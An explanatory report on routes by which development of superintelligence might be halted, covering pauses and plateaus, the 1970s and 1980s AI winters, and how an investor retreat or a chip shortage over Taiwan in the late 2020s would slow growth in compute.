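# How the development of superintelligence could be halted before it arrives: AI winters, warning shots and coordinated restraint

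## What counts as a halt, and the routes to one

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but a small group of companies is trying to. Some scientists, and some of the people who run those companies, want the work to stop or slow down because they doubt that humans could control the result. Work on a technology can also stop because investors lose interest, a scarce component runs out, or the science proves too hard.

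### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Today's frontier models are large language models, which produce text and computer code and can operate other software. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from a vast dataset, mainly by predicting what comes next in a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage, developers give the model tasks and reward it for succeeding. RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success takes a long time to show, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

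Both stages use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More compute has generally led to more capability. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute.

Anyone who wants to stop progress has to know which of these is driving it, and that changes over time. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, and that pretraining itself has only lately begun to improve again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that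 the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. If Mowshowitz is right, though, a ban on better pretraining in 2023 would not have stopped most of the progress OpenAI made over the next two years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* that there are few leading developers and that most of them work in northern California. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies also train large models, so a halt confined to the United States might do little to stop development worldwide.

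### Recursive self-improvement and the time available

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that each improvement would also speed up further improvement, and growth could become exponential. This affects the timing of any restraint, because once such a loop was running well, years of research might fit into months while legislatures and diplomats worked at their usual speed.

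Part of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research already exists. The main outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI in research. The true factor could be nearer 1.3 or 3, according to the passages that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October AI agents completed 46% of research tasks at the company that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in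 March. It also describes humans as still central to the work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest measurement of public models, dated 20 November 2026. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. According to Newsroom America, that length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, though models lagged on tasks that need judgement. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in one year and 64-fold in two, which leaves little time to negotiate a treaty. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter tasks than such charts project. The consensus even among those who fear extreme risks is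 that they are a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Halt, pause and slowdown

People who argue about stopping AI often use "halt", "pause" and "slowdown" interchangeably. In a halt, frontier capability stops growing across all developers who matter, whatever the cause. In a pause, one or more developers deliberately and temporarily stop a defined activity. In a slowdown, progress continues at a deliberately lower rate.

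Whether an event counts as a halt depends only on its effect. An AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse after AI falls short of expectations, could be a halt even though nobody wanted one. A pause is deliberate but may not halt development, because if one company stops training while its rivals continue, the most advanced models keep improving. A pause can also leave a compute overhang, which is computing power that accumulates while training is stopped and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends or somebody breaks it. A slowdown gives more time for safety work or politics, but superintelligence still arrives unless something else intervenes.

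Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly distinguishes slowing AI development from halting it. He wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He and those who want a halt would still disagree even if they agreed on the size of the danger, because their disagreement is partly about what rivals would do in the meantime.

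### Technical and cultural plateaus

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive powerful AI into four "survival stories". In two of them, powerful systems arrive and people survive either because the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment) or because people can detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Only the other two, the technical plateau and the cultural plateau, prevent such systems from arriving.

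In a technical plateau, progress stops because the science or engineering proves too hard. Intelligence may, for example, be a bundle of separate abilities, with no single quantity for engineers to keep raising. Larger language models may never learn to plan. Developers may also run out of human-written data and find that models learn poorly from artificial data. Against this, Cappelen and colleagues cite the scaling laws, observed regularities by which accuracy improves predictably as compute grows, and the prospect of recursive self-improvement. They add that disaster may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs controlling weapons and much of the economy could be enough.

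Their question differs from the question of a halt in two ways. First, a plateau at human level would stop superintelligence but leave the danger they describe, so it would count as a halt but not as a survival story. Second, they think in thousands of years, and they set the worries about data and planning partly aside because these may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia. If the question is whether progress could stall for ten years, those worries deserve more weight than the philosophers give them.

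In a cultural plateau, progress stops because humanity bans or shuns the research. Governments might permit existing systems and forbid stronger ones, though the line between them would be fuzzy. They might instead ban machine learning altogether, or even artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. An international agreement like the one on chemical weapons, or a taboo like the one against human cloning, could support the ban. Any agreement would need verification, so that each party could check that the others comply. It would also need a long enough breakout time, which is the time a violator would need to reach the forbidden capability. The specialised chips that train large models are scarce and very hard to manufacture, so governments could help meet both needs by monitoring their use or stopping production of the most powerful ones.

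Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. First, there is no consensus that AI threatens humanity's existence. Second, governments and companies are strongly tempted to build it, and resistance gets harder as AI spreads through private life and the economy. Third, development is a race in which the winner would collect the rewards while everyone shares the risk, so competitors may fail to agree on a ban even if they all agree on the danger.

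One possible path past these obstacles is for the major governments to conclude, after long public debate, that the technology is too dangerous. They might do so for moral reasons, with the abolition of slavery as a precedent, or because the people in power see that advanced AI would upset an order that favours them. Another possibility is that future AI systems might not want to improve themselves, an idea from Peter Salib, and might persuade humanity to adopt a ban. But AI persuasive enough to move governments may already be close to the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

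The remaining route to a halt is a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to restrain AI development. Such an event might settle the argument about whether the danger is real, and might also create a Schelling point, an obvious option on which rivals can converge without much negotiation, such as a ban on the particular capability that did the damage. Even a near-accident might be enough. Much depends on how large the event is, how plainly AI caused it and whether a small fix would have prevented it. The commercial incentive to continue development would remain, however, and might well outlast the public's alarm.

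A collapse in funding or in the supply of chips fits neither plateau well. The work stops because nobody pays for it or because the chips don't arrive, even though the science may be feasible and nobody has banned anything. An AI winter set off by failed research could count as a technical plateau, but investors can change their minds much faster than researchers can overcome a scientific barrier.

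### Häggström's three-way division

Häggström's 2026 scheme is simpler. Humanity escapes catastrophe if a technical obstacle makes AI capabilities level off in time, if alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or if people stop the race and impose a moratorium. The technical obstacle and the moratorium correspond roughly to the two plateaus. But his moratorium is less demanding than the three philosophers' ban, which is meant to stay stable for thousands of years. The moratorium could end once developers had properly established that it was safe to proceed, and a sufficiently powerful group of decision-makers could impose it without waiting for everyone else.

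He concedes that the division is not clean, but his mixed cases make it useful for thinking about halts. Suppose a serious technical obstacle delays superintelligence until 2070, and alignment researchers use the decades to solve a problem of middling difficulty. The obstacle alone would not have saved anyone, because developers eventually overcome it. Or suppose developers face a technical obstacle and heavily bureaucratic safety rules at the same time. They could have overcome either one alone, but the combination is so painful that they give up, even though nobody has banned superintelligence or shown it to be impossible. If this second case is at all realistic, rules too weak to stop AI during a boom might still stop it when progress is already difficult or money is short.

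Häggström takes all three of his outcomes seriously. He writes that growth curves of this kind tend to level off sooner or later, though he sees no strong reason to expect it soon. He also uses the scheme to argue that those who oppose a moratorium must be placing a good deal of trust in a technical obstacle or in easy alignment, and that they should say how much and why. He dismisses as fatalists those opponents who think a moratorium is impossible. Amodei does not fit neatly into either group. He thinks alignment is achievable with effort, and he objects to a pause partly because of who would be ahead when it ended.

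### Four questions for every case

A ban, a pause or a moratorium can stop very different amounts of work. To compare cases, it helps to ask what stopped, for whom, for how long, and what continued. The last question is the easiest to forget. Capability may keep rising if pretraining stops while RL training and algorithmic progress continue, and very little has stopped if companies withdraw a product but continue the research behind it.

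A small example is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay the start of pretraining for its next frontier model until January, as reported by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, about a third of one doubling period on METR's chart. The decision bound no other developer. Anthropic's existing models stayed available, and the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to work such as alignment. By the definitions above, this is a pause by a single developer in a single activity. It would become part of a halt only if the other leading developers stopped too, and for much longer than six weeks.

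## The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

Most histories of AI describe two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Governments and companies cut funding because they had not received the results they had paid for, not because they wanted to prevent superintelligence.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first funding cuts were in machine translation. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences into English. For about a decade the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation funded attempts to do the same with real scientific papers. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies on whether to continue.

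ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported poor results for machine translation. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct the computer's output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones. In a test on physics papers, people reading the raw output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people reading a human translation. There was also little need for the technology, because the government had more translators available than work for them.

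ALPAC estimated that the federal government spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996) reviewed the committee's appendix and thinks American machine translation research may have received only $12–13 million, since the total included foreign work, loosely related linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, but it wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In a separate statement, its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5–3 million a year, more than the government had been spending on average. He wrote it because the academy's reviewers feared that the report, read on its own, would end funding for computational linguistics too.

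Funders responded more to the report's pessimism than to its request for money. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and researchers long kept quiet about their interest in it. He also shows that the break was less sudden than people often assume. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before the report came out, and Georgetown's had received no money after 1963. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972. The University of Texas continued until 1975 and started again in 1978 with money from Siemens, the German engineering company.

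### The Lighthill report and the turn at DARPA

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain, as the American AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. The council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He spent two months on the survey. The council published it with replies from other scientists, and the collection is known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

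Lighthill thought that two kinds of AI research had clear aims and had made some respectable progress: advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and computer models of the nervous system. He mainly criticized the work meant to join these into a single science of intelligence, much of which involved robots. He reported a widespread feeling that progress in this work had been even more disappointing than elsewhere, and he found it hard to identify good reasons for funding it.

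Accounts of the council's motives differ. An overview attached to the text says the council asked Lighthill for an unbiased view. But the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) treats the affair as a case study in how scientists understand the relationship between research and practical applications. On Haigh's reading of that work, AI researchers had made vast promises based on narrow achievements, which left them open to a critic who questioned the connection.

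The British academic establishment and the council lost confidence in AI, and the government ended its support for AI research at most universities. Some research continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until 1982.

In the United States, the pressure came from Congress. During the 1960s, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than all the world's other funders combined, and it gave most of the money to MIT and Stanford. It backed well-connected groups without competitive review or a commitment to specific results. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much power over university research, and in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work that wasn't directly relevant to military needs. ARPA became DARPA (the D stands for Defense), and its grants came with more conditions. Haigh considers it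 unclear whether Lighthill's attack contributed much to these changes.

Haigh also doubts that the 1970s deserve to be called a winter. He points out that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, during what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. He suggests that any slowdown hurt a few elite laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs.

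This is good evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but weaker evidence about funding or results. A field can gain members while its best-equipped laboratories lose funding, and those laboratories matter most for a halt because they do the most advanced work. But research continued even there. During the 1970s, a group at Stanford under Edward Feigenbaum built Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and in doing so developed much of the technology behind the next boom.

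### The expert-systems boom

Mycin was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and asked the specialist about the mistakes. The most famous commercial example was XCON, also called R1, which turned customers' orders into detailed configurations for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. Its first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

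Fear of Japanese competition then brought in public money. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a massive American response, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. The Department of Defense eventually spent about $1 billion on the initiative. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that private investors also put in around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

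Some researchers were already nervous by 1984. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale used the phrase "AI winter", which he attributed to "some", so others had used it before him. He described a worst case, which he did not think likely, in which the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed, every start-up failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. An archived encyclopaedia entry, *AI winter*, credits the warning that introduced the term to Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky of MIT at the same meeting. The published transcript, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), does not support the part about Minsky, who was not one of the panellists.

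Schank, who was on the panel, gave the more specific warning. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain directly to the top of the Defense Department, and he thought their opinion mattered far more than the public's.

Other panellists disagreed. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, argued that disappointed customers would become better informed about what AI could do. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some of the companies to fail, but thought the government would sustain its funding and probably increase it. When an audience member asked which expert systems besides XCON had succeeded, McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much money they were saving.

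### The collapse after 1987

The makers of specialised computers were the first to suffer. Most AI researchers programmed in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated sold expensive workstations designed to run it. Manufacturers had produced perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and these overtook Lisp machines at far lower cost. The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. The cheaper computers ruined the firms that relied on Lisp machines, but they were good for AI research in the long run.

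Expert systems failed more slowly. They were unreliable on any case near the edge of their rules, and they could not learn, so people had to keep updating them as the world changed. A system meant to replace scarce experts therefore needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. Few other companies could afford that, particularly because the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists.

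Software firms had also misjudged what customers wanted. They sold "shells", which were expert systems without the knowledge, and customers had to supply that knowledge themselves, which was the expensive part. None of the four best-known firms exists today, but "collapse" suggests a quicker end than Senator's dates show. Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until they were acquired in 1998 and 1999, and Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007.

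Speech recognition was going well at DARPA, but other parts of the Strategic Computing Initiative were not, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. The agency gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and *AI winter* dates the end of the initiative's new AI spending to 1988. DARPA's leaders moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. Drew McDermott's scenario proved fairly accurate, except that Japan did not get out of computing.

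### How an AI winter works

An AI winter starts with promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Researchers had a financial reason to make such predictions. Their computers were expensive and their programs had little commercial use, so they depended on a few rich sponsors, who had to be convinced that a spectacular success was close.

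Next, a system fails in a way that an outsider can recognise, such as by garbling a translation or failing to keep a vehicle on the road. Budget officials then have trouble defending the spending. When only two or three bodies fund a field, several laboratories can close if one of them changes its mind. Companies that also fund the field tend to lose patience at about the same time, because the same promises attracted them.

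The loss of people and firms makes the cut harder to reverse. Researchers move to other subjects and students choose safer ones. Some researchers keep doing the same work under another name. Senator recalls proposals that used "decision support" or "machine intelligence" instead of "AI". A count of projects labelled "AI" will miss these, so it can overstate how deep a winter was.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups with university connections sold both at about the same time. But database companies such as Oracle thrived, while most buyers of expert systems struggled to develop the skills to use them. The comparison suggests that promises and hype alone do not cause a winter, and that a technology with enough satisfied customers can survive the disappointment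 of a government sponsor.

### What carried on, and how much time the winters cost

Several lines of research that became important later continued through the second winter. One was backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. It works backwards from the network's errors to calculate how each connection should change. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Most AI researchers then worked with explicit symbols and rules and had little interest in neural networks. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. People who worked on neural networks often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, so the collapse in the reputation of "AI" hurt them less.

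Speech recognition also advanced, increasingly through statistical methods that use recordings to estimate which words a sound probably represents. DARPA kept paying for language research during the winter, and in 1992 it gave the founding grant for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects speech and text for researchers. Even machine translation was recovering. According to a report from AAAI's 1994 conference, *Artificial Intelligence*, fully automatic translation was having remarkable success with restricted material such as company manuals. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

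Computers kept getting cheaper and faster through both winters because AI budgets had never paid for much of that progress. ALPAC had noted in 1966 that the computer industry paid for its own development and that spending on language processing had played a distinctly minor role.

The winters may have delayed today's AI by less than is often assumed. Current models descend from neural networks, while most of the funding lost in the late 1980s had been going to expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, also needed powerful graphics chips and huge quantities of data from the internet. Neither was available in 1990, and a bigger budget for expert systems would not have produced them. The winter may even have helped a little, because AI became more pluralistic when researchers lost faith in the dominant approaches, according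 to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM.

The case for a longer delay is strongest in machine translation, where American researchers went without substantial public funding for two decades. No one can know what the people who left would have discovered. Neural network research was also delayed, but partly because scientific opinion turned against it. Researchers largely abandoned an early type of network after Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that it could not perform certain simple logical operations. This happened before the usual start date of either winter.

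### The winters as halts

Neither winter was a halt by the definition used here, because the best systems in speech, chess and other areas kept improving. The cuts were also uneven between countries. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and warns that histories centred on the United States and Britain may exaggerate the decline. Even in the United States, the model computer science curriculum of 1991 made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every student should cover.

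How long the second winter lasted depends on the measure. Senator, who looks mainly at research trends and funding, ends it in the mid-1990s. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, because books in 2010 mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. AI was unfashionable for much longer than its progress was slow, so the shorter figure is a better guide to how long a winter might hold back capabilities, though even that overstates the delay.

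The first winter ended because of rivalry and a product that seemed to work. In Britain, it had lasted almost a decade when a review meeting in September 1982 produced plans that became part of the Alvey Programme, the country's response to Japan. The United States resumed large-scale funding a year later, also to compete with Japan. The second winter ended with technical success, above all the breakthrough of neural networks in computer vision in 2012. Both winters ended without anyone waiting for evidence that more capable AI would be safe, and nobody could have chosen when they ended.

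A future funding collapse could still slow AI research more than these did. In 1990, a researcher who had lost a grant could keep working on backpropagation with little more than a university salary and an ordinary workstation, but nobody can train a frontier model with those resources.

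## A funding or chip-supply collapse in the late 2020s

Frontier development now depends on growing supplies of money and chips. A third AI winter could begin if investors withdrew, if technical progress plateaued despite extra spending, or if chips and electricity ran short. The most abrupt shortage would come from a war over Taiwan. One of these could easily lead to another, since investors who saw progress stall would have little reason to pay for more data centres.

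### The money at stake

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. This spending pays for buildings, chips and other long-lived assets, some of them unrelated to AI. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

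Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay for computing capacity far beyond their present income. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures from its prospectus. Most of OpenAI's figures come from a December Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, which appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

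| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Reserves at the end of September | $131.8 billion | more than $130 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for compute | about $895 billion | about $750 billion by 2030 |

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would need about 13 years of it to cover its commitments, and OpenAI would need about 19. Both companies are counting on rapid growth, but Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Its revenue had risen by nearly 150% between the first and second quarters, based on figures in the German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

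Anthropic's day-to-day operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, before spending on equipment. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss of $104 billion over the nine months mainly reflects a non-cash charge on its convertible notes. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue.

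### If investors withdraw

Some investors already have doubts. In October OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal's sources largely blamed the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also reduced the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation.

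The news helped trigger a sell-off in technology shares. South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7% the next day. However, NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* cautions that the shortfall is not direct evidence of weaker chip orders.

Anthropic's initial public offering in November was a larger test of investor demand. Prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but by mid-November, after technology shares had fallen, they were discussing $1.1–1.3 trillion. Anthropic still priced its shares at $83, above the range it had set, and raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

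Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November. They fell as low as $73.85 six days later and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced its training delay. Investors evidently did not mind a pause of a few weeks, though the company's entry into global share indices and rumours of strong sales probably contributed to the rise.

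Swings this large within two weeks are poor evidence about the next five years. The companies' reserves are a better guide to how soon a withdrawal of funding would hurt them. Before the flotation, Anthropic held nearly twice the $69.8 billion it owed within twelve months. If investors had stopped putting in money after November 2026, Anthropic could probably have kept training for more than a year, and OpenAI's reserves would also have kept it going for a while. The companies' commitments for later years would have been at risk first.

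Circular financing could make a withdrawal spread faster. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing capacity. If an AI developer failed, suppliers that had invested in it would lose both its orders and the value of their stakes. Debt would add to the pressure because borrowers must make payments on fixed dates even if AI isn't earning money. Investors are already worried about the industry's debts, and Amodei hopes Anthropic will be able to borrow too, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

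An investor panic would hurt independent developers most. Google can pay for AI research out of search advertising and cloud services, and Chinese developers rely much less on American shareholders. A bankrupt company's chips would also keep working under a new owner. A panic could therefore force one or two companies to stop frontier training while others continued.

### What frozen spending would do

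The delay from a milder collapse is easier to calculate. If spending on training stopped growing but did not fall, how long would developers need to reach a milestone that had been two years away?

The calculation uses effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. Natural logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

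ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71

After a freeze, the same money still buys better chips each year. If hardware delivers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, growth becomes:

ln 1.4 + ln 3 = 0.34 + 1.10 = 1.44

That is 53% of the old rate, so the milestone takes 3.8 years. If algorithmic progress also halves because researchers have less compute for experiments, growth falls to 0.89, about a third of the old rate, and the milestone takes 6.1 years.

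The fivefold figure agrees with *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. But the same article puts the growth of OpenAI's total spending on compute at only about 2.2-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than the total because companies were giving training a larger share, and Epoch AI expected them to be able to do so for only another year or two. Fivefold growth may therefore end even without a freeze. In that case the milestone was already more than two years away, and the calculation overstates the delay a freeze would cause.

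The threefold figure is less certain, because relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. If those methods are the main source, algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute and a freeze would slow both, which favours the 6.1-year answer over the 3.8-year one. The 1.4 figure for hardware is also an assumption, and it would not hold in a chip shortage because prices would rise.

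A freeze in capital spending would also take effect more slowly than these sums imply. A company that buys the same number of chips every year keeps increasing its total compute until its old chips wear out or become too inefficient to run.

### Published models of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie algorithmic progress to compute much more tightly. They want to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to a standard economic model of ideas:

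dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After some months, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper derives from this that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

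The paper tests one prediction of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and time horizon was roughly a straight line, though it flattened a little at the top. The paper does not treat this result as decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If their rule is right, the frozen-spending example above is too optimistic. Compute growth would fall from 1.61 to 0.34, or 21% of its old rate, and algorithmic progress would fall with it, so the milestone would take 9.6 years.

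Epoch AI explains that a slowdown might occur even without a panic, because nobody knows how much money a far larger data centre will earn. Investors therefore prefer to expand in steps and see the results of each before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

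The largest sites show no sign of this yet. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to a June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But sites that open in 2026 reflect earlier decisions, so the forecast could still prove right.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, shows why the length of a collapse matters more than its depth. If the time horizon took twice as long to double, AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive 4.8 years later. A one-off halving of the time horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years. A severe crash followed by a quick recovery would therefore delay superintelligence less than a long period of cautious investment.

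The paper predicted that compute limits would slow progress somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. An older report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset a slowdown in compute. All these forecasts describe slower progress rather than a halt.

### If chips or power run short

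A war over Taiwan would come closer to halting development. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, has since opened a factory in Arizona, but the world still depends heavily on Taiwan for these chips. A blockade or invasion could quickly cut off most new AI chips, which would affect all the leading American developers at once.

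Chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep running, but developers' compute would stop growing. They would lose even the 1.4-fold yearly improvement that still helps when only spending is frozen. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow at 41% of its old rate, and the milestone otherwise two years away would take 4.9 years. If algorithmic progress halved, it would take 9.9 years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of the time horizon would eventually approach zero. This is the only one of the three triggers that would bring growth close to a halt in their model.

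The shortage could last years. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that substantially upgrading existing factories takes about two years and building new ones takes four to five. These are peacetime figures, and much of the upgrading time is spent waiting for machines from ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, whose deliveries a war could also disrupt. Governments might also reserve the remaining chips for military use, which could leave less compute for frontier AI, or more if officials saw AI as decisive in the war.

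Developers could also face shortages in peacetime. In April 2026 Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory chips to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Electricity is another constraint, because the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Some local governments also now restrict data centres.

Money and determination can shorten some of these waits. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. A gradual shortage would raise prices and favour the richest developers, so the most advanced AI would probably keep improving while smaller companies dropped out.

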